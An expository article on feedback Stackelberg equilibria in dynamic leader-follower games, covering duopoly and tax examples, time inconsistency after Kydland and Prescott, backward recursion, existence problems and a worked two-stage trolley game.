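# Feedback Stackelberg equilibria in leader-follower games over time, and their local approximations

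## Leaders and followers in games that unfold over time

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first, and a follower sees or infers that move and responds. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the game in 1934 for markets in which one firm dominates another. Economists have since used it to model governments that set policy before the private sector reacts, and engineers have used it to model cars merging into the same lane. In most of these situations each side moves many times, so it matters whether the leader commits to a whole plan at the start or chooses again at each step based on the current situation. The second arrangement leads to a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium.

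### One move each

Two firms sell the same good at a price equal to 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. They choose their outputs at the same time. If one firm produces $q$, the other earns $x(12-q-x)$ by producing $x$, which is highest at $x=(12-q)/2$. This is its best response, meaning a player's best choice given what the other does. Both firms are at a best response only when each produces 4, which makes the price 4 and earns each firm 16. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

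If one firm instead chooses its output first and the other sees that choice before responding, the leader knows that the follower will answer an output of $x$ with $(12-x)/2$. The leader's profit is therefore $x(12-x)/2$, which is largest at $x=6$. The follower produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

If both firms started at an output of 4 and one raised its output to 6 while its rival stayed at 4, the price would fall to 2 and the firm would earn only 12. When that firm moves first, however, its rival does best to cut output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader produces, so the price falls only half as fast. This depends on the leader being unable to change its output later. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would rather produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, and a follower who expected that change would not have gone down to 3.

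The two outcomes also differ with other numbers. In *The Computation of Approximate Feedback Stackelberg Equilibria*, Li, Sojoudi and colleagues (2024) solve the same duopoly for any linear price formula and any constant unit cost. By their formulas, the leader always produces 50% more than under simultaneous play, and the follower 25% less. The absolute difference grows without limit as the market grows, which is why they do not use the simultaneous solution in place of the sequential one.

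### States, policies and values

Suppose the same two firms meet every year. If the price formula stays the same and nothing carries over from one year to the next, they play a repeated game, meaning the same game each round with no state. The firms may remember earlier rounds and act on what they remember, but each year's profits depend only on that year's outputs.

In a dynamic game, by contrast, actions change the conditions of later play. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, mentions a duopoly in which the price adjusts gradually, at a rate that depends on the current price and on total output. If one firm floods the market this year, both firms face a lower price next year. The price is the state of this game, meaning the facts at a given time that matter for future play. For two cars on a motorway, the state would be their positions,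 speeds and headings.

Some notation makes the rest easier to follow. Write $x_t$ for the state at stage $t$, $u_t$ for the leader's action and $v_t$ for the follower's. The dynamics are a rule that turns the present state and the two actions into the next state:

$$x_{t+1}=f_t(x_t,u_t,v_t).$$

Each player pays a cost at every stage and perhaps one more at the end, and tries to keep the sum low. With $L$ for the leader and $F$ for the follower,

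$$J^i=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ell^i_t(x_t,u_t,v_t)+\ell^i_{T+1}(x_{T+1}),\qquad i\in\{L,F\}.$$

Minimising a cost, as engineers do, is equivalent to maximising a profit, as economists do, because a profit is a cost with the sign reversed. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action in each state. The follower's policy also depends on the action the leader takes in that state. A value function gives the total cost or payoff that a player can expect from each state onward.

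### Three kinds of leadership

In a game with several stages, "the leader moves first" can mean more than one thing. Bensoussan, Chen and Sethi (2012), in *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games*, set out three versions, which differ in what the leader announces and when, and in what each player can observe.

In an open-loop Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits at the start to a sequence of actions, one for each date. The follower learns the whole sequence before play begins and chooses its own full plan in response. In models with random shocks, the leader's actions may depend on the shocks, but they never depend on anything the follower does.

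In a global closed-loop Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader also commits at the start for the whole game, but to a rule that gives an action for each state, or even for each history of states. The follower knows the rule, and so has to consider how its own action will change the state and how the new state will change the leader's next action. This kind of commitment requires the leader to have considerable authority. Zheng, Basar and Cruz (1984) describe a leader whose superior position lets it announce a strategy in advance and enforce it on the others.

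A feedback Stackelberg equilibrium requires much less. At each stage, the leader observes the current state and chooses an action for that stage only. The follower sees the state and the leader's action and responds, the state changes, and the process repeats. Neither player announces later actions, but both foresee them because they can work out how the rest of the game will go. Simaan and Cruz (1973) introduced the idea in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*. Başar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) argue in *On the Dominance of Capitalists Leadership in a 'Feedback-Stackelberg' Solution* that it suits much of economic life, where custom or an institution obliges one party to act first in each period but doesn't oblige it to reveal, or even have, a plan for all later periods.

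The closed-loop and feedback versions differ in how long the leader's announcement binds, and a binding announcement lets the leader make threats. They need not differ in what the leader can see, since in both the leader may use a rule that depends only on the current state.

*Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games* (Hernández, Hernández-Santibáñez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows how much a threat can be worth. Two players put effort into a shared output that is also subject to random shocks. Both benefit equally from the final output, and each bears the cost of its own effort, which is half the effort squared. Play lasts one unit of time, output starts at zero, and the follower's effort is capped at 2. With an open-loop leader, each player exerts an effort of 1 and has an expected payoff of 1.5. The result is the same with a feedback leader, because the follower's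 best effort is 1 whatever the leader does at that moment, so the leader cannot influence it by moving first.

Suppose instead that the leader can commit to a rule and can observe both the output and the shocks, and so can work out the follower's effort. The leader announces an effort of 1 for as long as the follower supplies 2, and an effort below 0.5 whenever the follower supplies anything else. The follower does best to comply, so the leader never has to carry out the threat. The leader's payoff rises to 2.5 and the follower's falls to 1. A feedback leader could not use this threat, because the follower would know that cutting effort below 1 would hurt the leader too.

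A milder rule that depends only on current output has some of the same effect. The leader promises more effort when output is above a planned path and less when it is below, so the follower works harder to keep output up. Hernández and colleagues stress that the exact ranking of the leader's payoffs is specific to this example, and the tie between open-loop and feedback leadership certainly is. More generally, a leader who can commit at the start to any rule that depends on the state can at least copy the feedback leader's rule, and sometimes does better.

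The original papers use "closed-loop" and "feedback" inconsistently. Cruz noted in 1975 that other fields used the two terms interchangeably, and proposed calling the stage-by-stage solution simply the Stackelberg equilibrium strategy. Later authors mostly kept "feedback". Hernández and colleagues use "closed-loop" in their own sense, to mean that players observe the path of the output but not the shocks behind it. Lü, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, study a "closed-loop equilibrium strategy" for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and prove that it amounts to a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium. Because usage varies, checking how long the leader's announcement binds is safer than relying on the label.

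### Solving the game from the last stage backward

A practical advantage of the feedback equilibrium is that one can compute it stage by stage, starting at the last stage. Li and colleagues define the procedure for two players as follows.

After the last stage no choices remain, so each player's value is the final cost: $V^i_{T+1}(x)=\ell^i_{T+1}(x)$. Now step back to stage $T$, and take any state $x$ and any action $u$ that the leader might choose there. The follower picks the action that minimises this stage's cost plus the value of the state to which it leads:

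$$\pi^F_t(x,u)\in\arg\min_v\;\ell^F_t(x,u,v)+V^F_{t+1}\big(f_t(x,u,v)\big).$$

Repeating this for every $u$ gives the follower's whole response rule at that state. The leader then solves a problem of the same form, with the response rule in place of the follower's action:

$$\pi^L_t(x)\in\arg\min_u\;\ell^L_t\big(x,u,\pi^F_t(x,u)\big)+V^L_{t+1}\big(f_t(x,u,\pi^F_t(x,u))\big).$$

Once both players' choices at $x$ are determined, let $V^L_t(x)$ and $V^F_t(x)$ be the leader's and follower's total costs from $x$ onward. After computing both for every state, the calculation moves back one stage and uses them as the future values. It needs both because the leader at stage $t-1$ cannot predict the follower's choice without knowing $V^F_t$.

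A small case from Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Stackelberg Stopping Games*, lets one do this by hand. A sponsor (the leader) funds a project and a developer (the follower) carries it out. At date 0 and again at date 1 either of them can end it. If both carry on to date 2, the project is complete and each receives 4. The payoffs for ending earlier are these, with the sponsor's first:

| | Sponsor alone ends it | Both end it | Developer alone ends it |
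|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Date 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 3 |

These are payoffs, so the players maximise. At date 1, if the sponsor ends the project, the developer does better to end it too (2 against 1), and the sponsor gets 5. If the sponsor carries on, so does the developer (4 against 3), and the sponsor gets 4. The sponsor therefore ends the project, and the values to carry back are 5 for the sponsor and 2 for the developer.

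If the sponsor ends the project at date 0, the developer prefers not to withdraw as well (3 against 2), and the sponsor gets 3. If the sponsor carries on, the developer can get 3 by leaving now or 2, the value carried back from date 1, by staying. The developer leaves, and the sponsor gets 2. The sponsor therefore ends the project at date 0, and each player receives 3.

If the sponsor could bind itself at date 0 to stay until date 2, the developer would stay too, and both would get 4. Without a binding commitment, the sponsor's promise to stay is not credible, because it could get 5 by leaving at date 1. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The feedback solution is the best the sponsor can do given this temptation.

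### What holds from every state, and what does not

The backward calculation produces an action for every state at every stage, including states that the players never expect to reach. If a gust of wind or a mistake moves the game to an unexpected state, the policies for the remaining stages already solve the game that starts there. Game theorists call this property subgame perfection. It also holds under random shocks, provided that their distribution depends only on the current state and actions. Başar and colleagues point out that the same backward method still applies in that case, with expected future values in place of certain ones. An open-loop leader fixes its actions in advance, so it cannot adjust them when the game reaches an unexpected state.

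Scholars appear to disagree about whether "subgame perfect" is the right description. Li and colleagues use it without reservation. Zhang and Zhou warn against reading their equilibrium as subgame perfect between leader and follower, because a leader who could commit at date 0 would abandon it, as the sponsor would. The two positions describe different games, since letting the leader commit for longer changes the game. Başar and colleagues treat a game of $T$ stages as one of $2T$ stages, in which leader and follower alternate. Both see the current state, and the follower also sees the move the leader has just made. Neither can commit beyond a single move in this longer game, and the feedback solution is an equilibrium of it.

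In a one-shot game where the follower always has a single best response, the leader can never do worse than under simultaneous play. In the duopoly, for example, the leader could produce 4, its quantity under simultaneous play, and the follower would answer with 4. In a game with several stages, this argument holds only within the current stage, with the future values held fixed. Those values come from later stages in which the leader also moves first, and they may be worse for the leader than the values under simultaneous play. Başar and colleagues recall that Simaan and Cruz had already found an example in which feedback leadership leaves the leader no better off than simultaneous moves would, and they suspect that this discouraged economists from using the concept.

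Their own model gives a more encouraging result. Workers claim a share of output, losing some production in the process, and capitalists decide how much of the rest to invest. When the capitalists announce their investment first in each period, the workers moderate their claims and both groups are better off than under simultaneous play. When the workers move first, the outcome is the same as under simultaneous play.

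### When there is no equilibrium to find

Each step of the recursion requires finding a minimum. One always exists when both players choose from finite lists of actions over a finite number of stages, so the recursion can be completed. When actions are continuous, a minimum may not exist, because a tiny change in the leader's action can make the follower's response jump.

The sponsor-developer example shows this too, if the sponsor may commit in advance to ending the project at date 1 with some probability $p$. The developer then expects $4-2p$ from staying and 3 from leaving at once, so it stays if $p$ is below one half. The sponsor expects $4+p$ while the developer stays, and therefore wants $p$ as close to one half as possible. At exactly one half the developer is indifferent. Zhang and Zhou assume that an indifferent developer leaves, which reduces the sponsor's payoff from nearly 4.5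 to 2. The sponsor has no optimal $p$ under this assumption, because for any $p$ below one half, a slightly larger one is better.

This sponsor commits ahead of time, but the same gap can occur within a single stage of the feedback recursion. According to Li and colleagues, this can happen even when every player's cost is convex (bowl-shaped). The follower's policy may jump, and substituting it into the leader's cost makes that cost jump too, so the leader may approach a lowest cost without reaching it. More stages or players create more places where this can happen, since each player's problem is nested inside another's.

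How the follower breaks ties therefore matters. If the developer stayed when indifferent, the sponsor would choose one half and collect exactly 4.5. In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader–Follower Stochastic Games*, Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. An equilibrium under this convention is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Such an equilibrium may not exist among stationary policies, which use the same rule at every date. Bucarey Lopez, Ordóñez and colleagues (2019) give counterexamples in games with discounted future payoffs.

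An equilibrium exists if every player's policy is continuous in the state and in the earlier players' actions, and if the costs are continuous over a closed and bounded set of choices. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) assumes that both players' costs are strictly convex in their actions, which makes the follower's best response unique and continuous in the leader's strategy. For games without a final stage, *Self-consistent Feedback Stackelberg Equilibria for Infinite Horizon Stochastic Games* proves that an equilibrium exists for typical cost functions, though under further conditions. Other theorists settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

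Zhang and Zhou take that last approach by adding a term to the follower's payoff that rewards randomness. The developer's probability of leaving then rises smoothly as leaving becomes more attractive, instead of switching abruptly from staying to leaving at one half. In their setting, the smoothed game always has an equilibrium, which is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game when the added term is small enough.

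### Two limits that are easy to confuse

The smooth response rule can serve two unrelated purposes, which are easy to confuse. Zhang and Zhou use it mainly as a mathematical device to ensure that an equilibrium exists. Psychologists and economists use the same formula to describe people who choose better actions more often, but not always, which is called a noisy-rational response. In a model of a hurried driver, the formula would be a claim about how the driver behaves.

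The first purpose concerns the planner, whoever or whatever computes the leader's policy. The recursion has to be solved for every state, and when states are continuous, the direct method is to lay a grid over them. In the lane-merging problem that Li and colleagues study, four numbers describe each of two cars. Ten grid values for each number give a hundred million states, and at each state and stage the planner must try every action of the leader against every response of the follower. A planner without enough computing power for this has to approximate, for instance by accepting a local equilibrium, which is a trajectory that no player can improve by a small change of action. The follower in such a calculation may still be perfectly rational.

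The follower's limited cognition is a separate problem. A person may look only one step ahead, misjudge the odds, or keep to a habit. Even a planner with unlimited computing power who solved the recursion exactly would make mistakes against such a person, because the first minimisation in the recursion would predict the wrong response.

The duopoly illustrates both errors. Suppose first that the follower is fully rational, but the planner only has time to try outputs in multiples of four. Outputs of 4 and 8 both earn 16, so the planner misses the maximum of 18, which lies between them. A finer grid would fix this. Now suppose the planner finds the exact answer, 6, but the follower keeps producing 4 out of habit. The price drops to 2 and the leader earns 12, less than the 16 it would have earned by not trying to lead. More computation would not fix this second error; the planner needs a better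 model of how the follower chooses.

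## A tax announced in advance: why the leader's best plan does not last

A leader that cannot commit to a plan can do badly, even if it has unlimited computing power and a perfectly rational follower. The sponsor who could not credibly promise to stay had this problem. With a tax example, we can calculate how much the leader loses by being unable to commit.

### One firm, one tax

The government is the leader and a firm is the follower. In the first period the firm builds capital $k$ at a cost of $k^2/2$. In the second period the capital yields $k$, and the government takes a share $\tau$ of that yield, between 0 and 1. The firm ends up with $(1-\tau)k-k^2/2$. The government gets $\tau k-\tau^2/2$, which is its revenue minus the cost of enforcing the tax. When the tax falls due, the firm has already built and paid for its capital, so $k$ is the state in the second period.

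Suppose first that the government announces the tax before the firm builds, and has to keep to it. This is open-loop leadership. The firm's payoff is highest at $k=1-\tau$, so the government's payoff is

$$\tau(1-\tau)-\tfrac12\tau^2=\tau-\tfrac32\tau^2,$$

which peaks at $\tau=1/3$. The firm builds $2/3$, and the government gets $2/9-1/18=1/6$.

If the government reconsiders the tax after the firm has invested, $k$ stays at $2/3$ whatever rate it chooses, so the government's payoff is $\frac23\tau-\frac12\tau^2$. This is highest at $\tau=2/3$, where it equals $2/9$. The firm then keeps a third of its output, which is $2/9$. It spent the same amount on capital, so its profit is zero.

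Under feedback play, the government sets the tax after seeing $k$, and its best choice is $\tau=k$ (or 1, if $k$ is above 1). The firm foresees this, so it maximises $(1-k)k-k^2/2=k-\frac32k^2$ and builds only $1/3$. The tax is also $1/3$, the same rate as under the binding promise, but it applies to half as much capital, and the government gets $1/9-1/18=1/18$. The government gains no advantage from moving first in each period, because it has nothing to decide in the first period and the firm has nothing to decide in the second.

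The government does best when it can commit to a rule. It can announce a tax of 0.4 if the firm builds exactly 1.2 units of capital, and a tax of 1 if the firm builds any other amount. If the firm complies, it keeps $0.6\times1.2=0.72$, which equals the cost of the capital, so it ends with 0. If it doesn't comply, it loses everything it spends, so its best alternative is to build nothing, which also leaves it with 0. If the firm breaks this tie in the government's favour, the government gets $0.48-0.08=0.4$. To avoid relying on the tie, the government can require 1.19 units instead, which leaves the firm slightly better off than building nothing and still brings the government 0.396.

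No other rule gives the government more than 0.4. The firm can always build nothing, so it will never build more than $2(1-\tau)$, the amount at which its profit falls to zero. The government's payoff is therefore at most $2\tau(1-\tau)-\tau^2/2$, which has a maximum of 0.4.

| | Tax | Capital | Government's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax announced and kept | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 (0.167) | 2/9 (0.222) |
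| Same promise, broken | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 (0.222) | 0 |
| Feedback play | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/18 (0.056) | 1/6 (0.167) |
| Rule with a threat | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The ability to keep a simple promise triples the government's payoff, from 1/18 to 1/6, and raises the firm's from 1/6 to 2/9. A broken promise or a threat leaves the firm with nothing, less than it would earn under feedback play.

### What changes between the two dates

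In the first period, the government announces a low tax to encourage the firm to build. By the second period the firm has built, so the tax can no longer influence that decision, and raising the tax from 1/3 to 2/3 brings in more revenue than it adds in enforcement costs. The best tax has therefore changed, even though the government has learned nothing new and its preferences are the same. A plan is time-consistent if it is still best when the planner re-examines it later, so the plan to tax at 1/3 is not time-consistent.

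A single decision-maker with ordinary costs does not have this problem, because the rest of an optimal plan is still the best plan from the state it has reached. Control theorists call this the principle of optimality, and the backward calculation depends on it. Cruz points out that the principle holds for the follower as long as the leader keeps to its strategy, because the follower then faces an ordinary minimisation problem. In the example, the firm has no reason to regret building 2/3 if the tax stays at 1/3. The principle does not generally hold for the leader.

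The rule with the threat is even more fragile. Suppose the firm ignores it and builds 0.6. Carrying out the threat would give the government $0.6-0.5=0.1$, while a tax of 0.6 would give it 0.18. Punishing the firm would lower the government's payoff by 0.08, and unlike in a repeated game, there is no later period in which a reputation for toughness could make up the loss. The reward for compliance is no more believable, since after the firm has built 1.2 the government could take everything and get 0.7 instead of 0.4. A firm that doubts whether the rule binds will therefore ignore both the threat and the reward and build 1/3.

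In longer games, the leader's plan creates expectations that the leader later has an incentive to disappoint. QuantEcon's lecture *Stackelberg Plans* works through a duopoly in which both firms face costs for changing their output. The follower takes the leader's future output into account when adjusting today, so the leader plans its whole output path at the start to influence those adjustments. To carry out the plan, the leader must track both firms' current outputs and the adjustment that the original plan was meant to induce from the follower at each date. The lecture compares a leader who honours that intended adjustment with a "reborn" leader who inherits the same outputs but may choose the adjustment afresh. The difference between their values is what the leader could gain by abandoning its plan.

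Lü and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and no noise, the leader's best plan is time-inconsistent from any starting state other than zero. This holds whether the plan consists of fixed actions or of a rule that depends on the state. The equations for the plan include a variable that measures how much the leader would gain or lose if the follower valued the future differently. This variable is zero at the start, when the leader has not yet given the follower any expectations to rely on, and a leader who replanned later would reset it to zero. The old and new plans can therefore agree at every date only if the variable stays at zero throughout, and the equations then imply that the state is zero as well.

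### The two papers of 1973

Control engineers described the problem in leader-follower games before economists did. In *On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, Simaan and Cruz (1973) extended Stackelberg's idea from single moves to games that unfold over time. They derived the leader's best open-loop plan for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and applied it to a pursuit in which the two sides' goals are not exact opposites.

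In their second paper of that year, Simaan and Cruz let the players' actions depend on the state as well as on time. They used a two-stage game with finitely many states to show that the leader's best rule for the whole game need not be its best rule for the second stage alone, so the principle of optimality fails. Their remedy was the feedback solution, which rules out every plan that the leader would later want to change. In the tax example, this leaves only taxes equal to $k$.

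According to Cruz, a leader who uses the original definition but is free to recompute its plan during the game carries out only the first part of each plan before replacing it, and its strategy may fluctuate. A later section works through such replanning in a small game.

Later authors disagree about who noticed the inconsistency first. Lü and colleagues credit the 1973 example. Zhang and Zhou credit the economist Finn Kydland, who studied games with one dominant player and several others and concluded that the feedback solution was the only one that replanning would leave unchanged. Kydland published this in 1977, after the engineers' example. The two groups knew of each other's work. In his 1975 survey, Cruz suggested the stagewise solution for a model of economic stabilisation that Kydland and Edward Prescott had presented at a conference two years earlier, with the government as leader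 and the private sector as follower.

### Rules and discretion

Two years after that survey, Kydland and Prescott argued that governments should avoid the stagewise solution if they can. They had set out to show that control theory could guide economic policy. They knew that its solution fell short of the best outcome, and at first thought this a minor flaw. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, call a policy consistent if each period's decision is the best one given everything that people have already done, and if later decisions will be made in the same way. Their two-period argument compares this with the best policy overall. Applied to the tax example, the consistent policy satisfies

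$$k-\tau=0,$$

while the best policy satisfies

$$k-\tau+\tau\,\frac{dk}{d\tau}=0.$$

The extra term is the effect of the expected tax on the capital the firm builds beforehand. With $k=1-\tau$, the second condition gives the committed tax of 1/3. The two policies are the same only if the later decision has no effect on earlier behaviour, or if that effect does not matter to the policymaker.

Kydland and Prescott mostly have in mind an economy with many private agents, each too small to affect policy on its own. If many small firms supply the capital in the tax example, each takes the expected tax as given and builds $1-\tau$, and the government then sets $\tau$ equal to average capital. Capital and the tax rate both equal 1/2, and the government gets 1/8, compared with 1/18 when there is a single large firm. The large firm builds less because it knows that each extra unit will raise its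 own tax rate. In both cases the government gets less than the 1/6 it could have had by keeping a promise.

Their examples from public policy have the same structure. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there it will pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build there. Once an inventor has produced something useful, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few people would invest in inventing under such a policy. In their model of inflation, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected. Policymakers are therefore tempted to add a little inflation after people have formed their expectations. People anticipate this, so inflation ends up higher and unemployment no lower.

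Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that uses an investment tax credit to stabilise an industry. The government calculates its best rule assuming that firms will keep investing as they have. The firms then adapt to the new rule, economists re-estimate how firms invest, and the government calculates again. This process usually settled on a consistent policy, but in every such case another simple rule performed better, usually by a substantial amount. In one case, results improved for two rounds and then deteriorated until they were clearly worse than with no active policy. In another, the process never settled, and each round produced larger fluctuations than the last.

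The problem arises even under a sensible, far-sighted government. Kydland and Prescott stress that a consistent policymaker takes the whole future into account, but has no way to make its successors consider how expectations of their decisions affect behaviour today. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it especially surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, which have no conflicting interests. In a later chapter on taxation, Kydland and Prescott add that an optimal tax policy will almost surely be inconsistent. The Nobel committee's background paper for their prize (2004) presents the problem as the main insight of their 1977 article.

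### When should a model treat a promise as kept?

Both sides in the debate accept the arithmetic. They disagree about which of the resulting outcomes describes a real leader.

Those who model commitment can point to institutions that provide it. A law against building on the flood plain removes the government's later dilemma. Kydland and Prescott suggest that legislatures could set tax and monetary rules that take effect only after a two-year delay, leaving almost no room for last-minute changes. They also favor simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. Zhang and Zhou cite regulation and contract design as settings in which one party commits before the other responds. Software can also provide commitment. If a company has installed the same program in thousands of machines, each machine will apply the announced rule even where an exception would benefit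 the company. This commitment lasts only until the next update and influences only people who know the rule.

Başar and Selbuz (1979) consider the dynamic Stackelberg solution, in which the leader commits to a strategy in advance, most appropriate when the leader has enough power to enforce that strategy on the other player. But power over the follower does not bind the leader's own later choices, and it can make the leader's promises harder to believe. In the tax example, the government breaks its word because nothing stops it from raising the tax. Kydland and Prescott describe the opposite case, in which a ruling majority of workers adopts a constitution that prevents it from seizing capitalists' wealth. The capitalists then save more, and the workers' wages rise.

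The argument for the feedback solution is that a model should not assume the leader will keep a promise that nobody can enforce and that the leader will gain by breaking. In the tax example, that assumption would overstate the government's payoff by a factor of three and the firm's investment by a factor of two. Başar and colleagues give two more reasons to prefer the feedback solution to open-loop leadership. The open-loop problem does not split into one smaller problem per period, and a plan that cannot adapt is difficult to use in practice because most economic models are simplified pictures of uncertain events. The second reason applies much less to a rule that responds to the state than to a fixed sequence of actions.

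A third type of leader plans as if it were committed and then changes its mind. Zhang and Zhou trace these types to earlier work on individuals whose preferences change over time. Such a person may precommit, naively follow whichever plan looks best at each moment, or choose a plan their future selves will be willing to carry out. A naive government announces a tax of 1/3, intending to keep it, and later imposes 2/3. It gets 2/9, more than an honest government gets, but only if the firm is also naive.

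Commitment can also be partial. Suppose everyone knows that the government will keep its promise with probability one half, and will otherwise set whatever tax it likes after the firm has built. Its best announcement is a tax of $6/23$, or about 0.26. The firm builds $10/23$, and the government's expected payoff is $2/23$, or about 0.087. A half-reliable promise thus adds less than a third of what full commitment would add to the feedback payoff. Anyone applying this to an actual law or contract would want to know how often comparable promises have been kept when breaking them became profitable.

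### Proposals in between

Several theorists have looked for solutions that keep some of the advantages of commitment without relying on promises the leader would break. Chen and Zadrozny, in *An Anticipative Feedback Solution for the Infinite-Horizon, Linear-Quadratic, Dynamic, Stackelberg Game*, develop a suggestion by Kydland for games with no final period. Each player's action is a linear function of the current state, with constant coefficients. The ordinary feedback solution comes from dynamic programming, one stage at a time. Chen and Zadrozny instead vary the coefficients directly and get a different solution of the same form, which the leader prefers. They illustrate it with a duopoly.

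A leader cannot simply pick the linear rule that suits it best at the start. Kydland and Prescott found in their tax-credit model that the best such rule depended on the initial state, so a government that reconsidered later would want a different one. Chen and Zadrozny describe their solution as consistent but suboptimal, meaning that the leader does less well than it would with full commitment. Their approach also does not help the government in the two-period example, because in the last period a government free to choose will always set $\tau=k$, and the firm's choice follows from that.

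*Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games: Time-Consistent Open-Loop Solution* (2022) keeps the fixed sequence of actions but looks for one that the leader will not want to revise. Such a plan is "weakly" time-consistent, meaning only that it remains best as long as everyone has followed it. The feedback solution is "strongly" time-consistent because it remains a solution whatever the players did before. In the tax example, a tax of 1/2 is weakly time-consistent. A firm that takes the tax as fixed builds 1/2, and the government then has no reason to change the tax. If the firm builds any other amount, the government will want a different tax, and a single large firm that realises this will build only 1/3.

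The most recent proposal, by Lü and colleagues in April 2026, comes closer to global leadership. The leader announces a linear rule for the rest of the game, and the follower chooses its best response to that whole rule. The leader then considers changing the rule for a very short time and then returning to it, while the follower responds optimally to the changed rule. The original rule is a closed-loop equilibrium strategy if no such change, at any time or in any state, lowers the leader's cost to a first approximation.

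Lü and colleagues regard this as more realistic than the usual continuous-time definition of a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium, which tests the follower's response only against the strategy the leader actually uses. They argue that a leader cannot make a follower accept a response that is optimal only against that strategy. This criticism does not apply to the stage-by-stage recursion, in which the follower has a best response to every action the leader might take. The two approaches lead to the same equations, so the leader gains nothing over feedback play. The new derivation gives the feedback solution a more rigorous justification in continuous time, where earlier authors had reached it by shrinking each stage towards zero without proving that the procedure converges.

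It also widens the range of games known to have such a solution. Earlier results required either a short game or random shocks whose size the players could not influence. Lü and colleagues prove that their equations have a unique solution over any finite period in three cases. In the first two, a single number describes the state, and the follower's actions either always affect the size of the shocks or never do. The third allows several state variables, provided that the follower can push the state in every direction and has no effect on the shocks. It is not yet known whether equilibria with nonlinear rules also exist.

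## One small game solved by feedback, by a fixed plan and by replanning

In the tax example, the firm acted only in the first period and the government only in the second. When both players act at every stage, the leader's promises change how hard the follower works. Such a game can be solved by hand in several ways if it has only two stages and its state is a single number.

Suppose two people are pushing a trolley back to a mark on the floor. The state $x$ is the trolley's distance from the mark. The leader moves it by $u$ and the follower by $v$, so

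$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+v_t,\qquad x_0=1.$$

There are two stages. Each player pays the square of its own push at each stage, plus the squares of the trolley's next two positions:

$$J^L=u_0^2+u_1^2+x_1^2+x_2^2,\qquad J^F=v_0^2+v_1^2+x_1^2+x_2^2.$$

Pushes towards the mark are negative. Both players want the trolley at the mark, but each would rather the other did the pushing. This is a linear-quadratic (LQ) game, meaning that its dynamics are linear and its costs are quadratic. If the players chose their pushes simultaneously in each stage, each would begin with a push of −0.355 and have a total cost of 0.229.

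### Feedback: working back from the last push

We solve the last stage first, with the trolley at $x_1$. For any push $u_1$ by the leader, the follower minimises $v_1^2+(x_1+u_1+v_1)^2$ by covering half the remaining distance, so $v_1=-(x_1+u_1)/2$. The leader's cost is then $u_1^2+(x_1+u_1)^2/4$, which is lowest at $u_1=-x_1/5$. The follower pushes $-2x_1/5$ and the trolley ends at $2x_1/5$. The cost of this stage is $x_1^2/5$ for the leader and $8x_1^2/25$ for the follower.

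Now step back to the first stage. Adding the cost of the position $x_1$ itself, the leader's future cost is $\frac65x_1^2$ and the follower's is $\frac{33}{25}x_1^2$. The follower therefore minimises $v_0^2+\frac{33}{25}(1+u_0+v_0)^2$, which gives $v_0=-\frac{33}{58}(1+u_0)$ and leaves the trolley at $\frac{25}{58}(1+u_0)$. The leader's total cost is

$$u_0^2+\tfrac65\left(\tfrac{25}{58}\right)^2(1+u_0)^2.$$

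This is lowest at $u_0=-0.182$, where the leader's cost is 0.1823. (The two numbers match in size because $u^2+c(1+u)^2$ has its minimum at $u=-c/(1+c)$, where its value is $c/(1+c)$.) The follower's first push is −0.465, and its cost is 0.3804. Moving first at each stage cuts the leader's cost by a fifth compared with simultaneous play, and the follower does more of the pushing.

### A fixed plan: announcing both pushes at the start

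An open-loop leader announces $u_0$ and $u_1$ together, and the follower chooses both of its own pushes in response. Setting the derivatives of the follower's cost to zero gives the positions that follow from any announcement:

$$x_1=\frac{2(1+u_0)-u_1}{5},\qquad x_2=\frac{(1+u_0)+2u_1}{5}.$$

When we put these into the leader's cost, the terms that multiply $u_0$ and $u_1$ together cancel, and what remains is

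$$u_0^2+u_1^2+\tfrac15\left[(1+u_0)^2+u_1^2\right].$$

The best plan is $u_0=-1/6$ and $u_1=0$, at a cost of 1/6, or 0.1667. The follower pushes −1/2 and then −1/6, and pays 0.4167.

The leader does best to plan no push at the second stage, even though it wants the trolley closer to the mark. If it promised a small push, the trolley would end up closer, but the follower would expect the help and push less at the first stage, leaving $x_1$ further out. For a very small push, these two effects on the leader's cost cancel exactly, and the effort of pushing adds to that cost.

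A feedback leader cannot make that promise. The follower knows that the leader will cover a fifth of whatever distance remains, so it pushes 0.465 at the first stage instead of 0.5. The leader makes up part of the shortfall by pushing 0.182 instead of 0.167.

### Replanning after the first push

After the first stage of the fixed plan, the trolley is at 1/3. The follower has already made its early push, so an offer of help can no longer discourage that push. If the leader solves the game again from here, it prefers a push of −1/15 to the planned push of zero.

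Receding-horizon planning means solving for a plan, carrying out its first step and then solving again from the new state. Its result in this game depends on what the follower expects. If the follower believes the original plan, it pushes −1/2 at the first stage, and replanning lowers the leader's cost from 0.1667 to 0.1611. If the follower foresees the replanning, it pushes only −0.474, and the leader's cost is 0.1826. The leader's initial forecast of 0.1667 is wrong in both cases.

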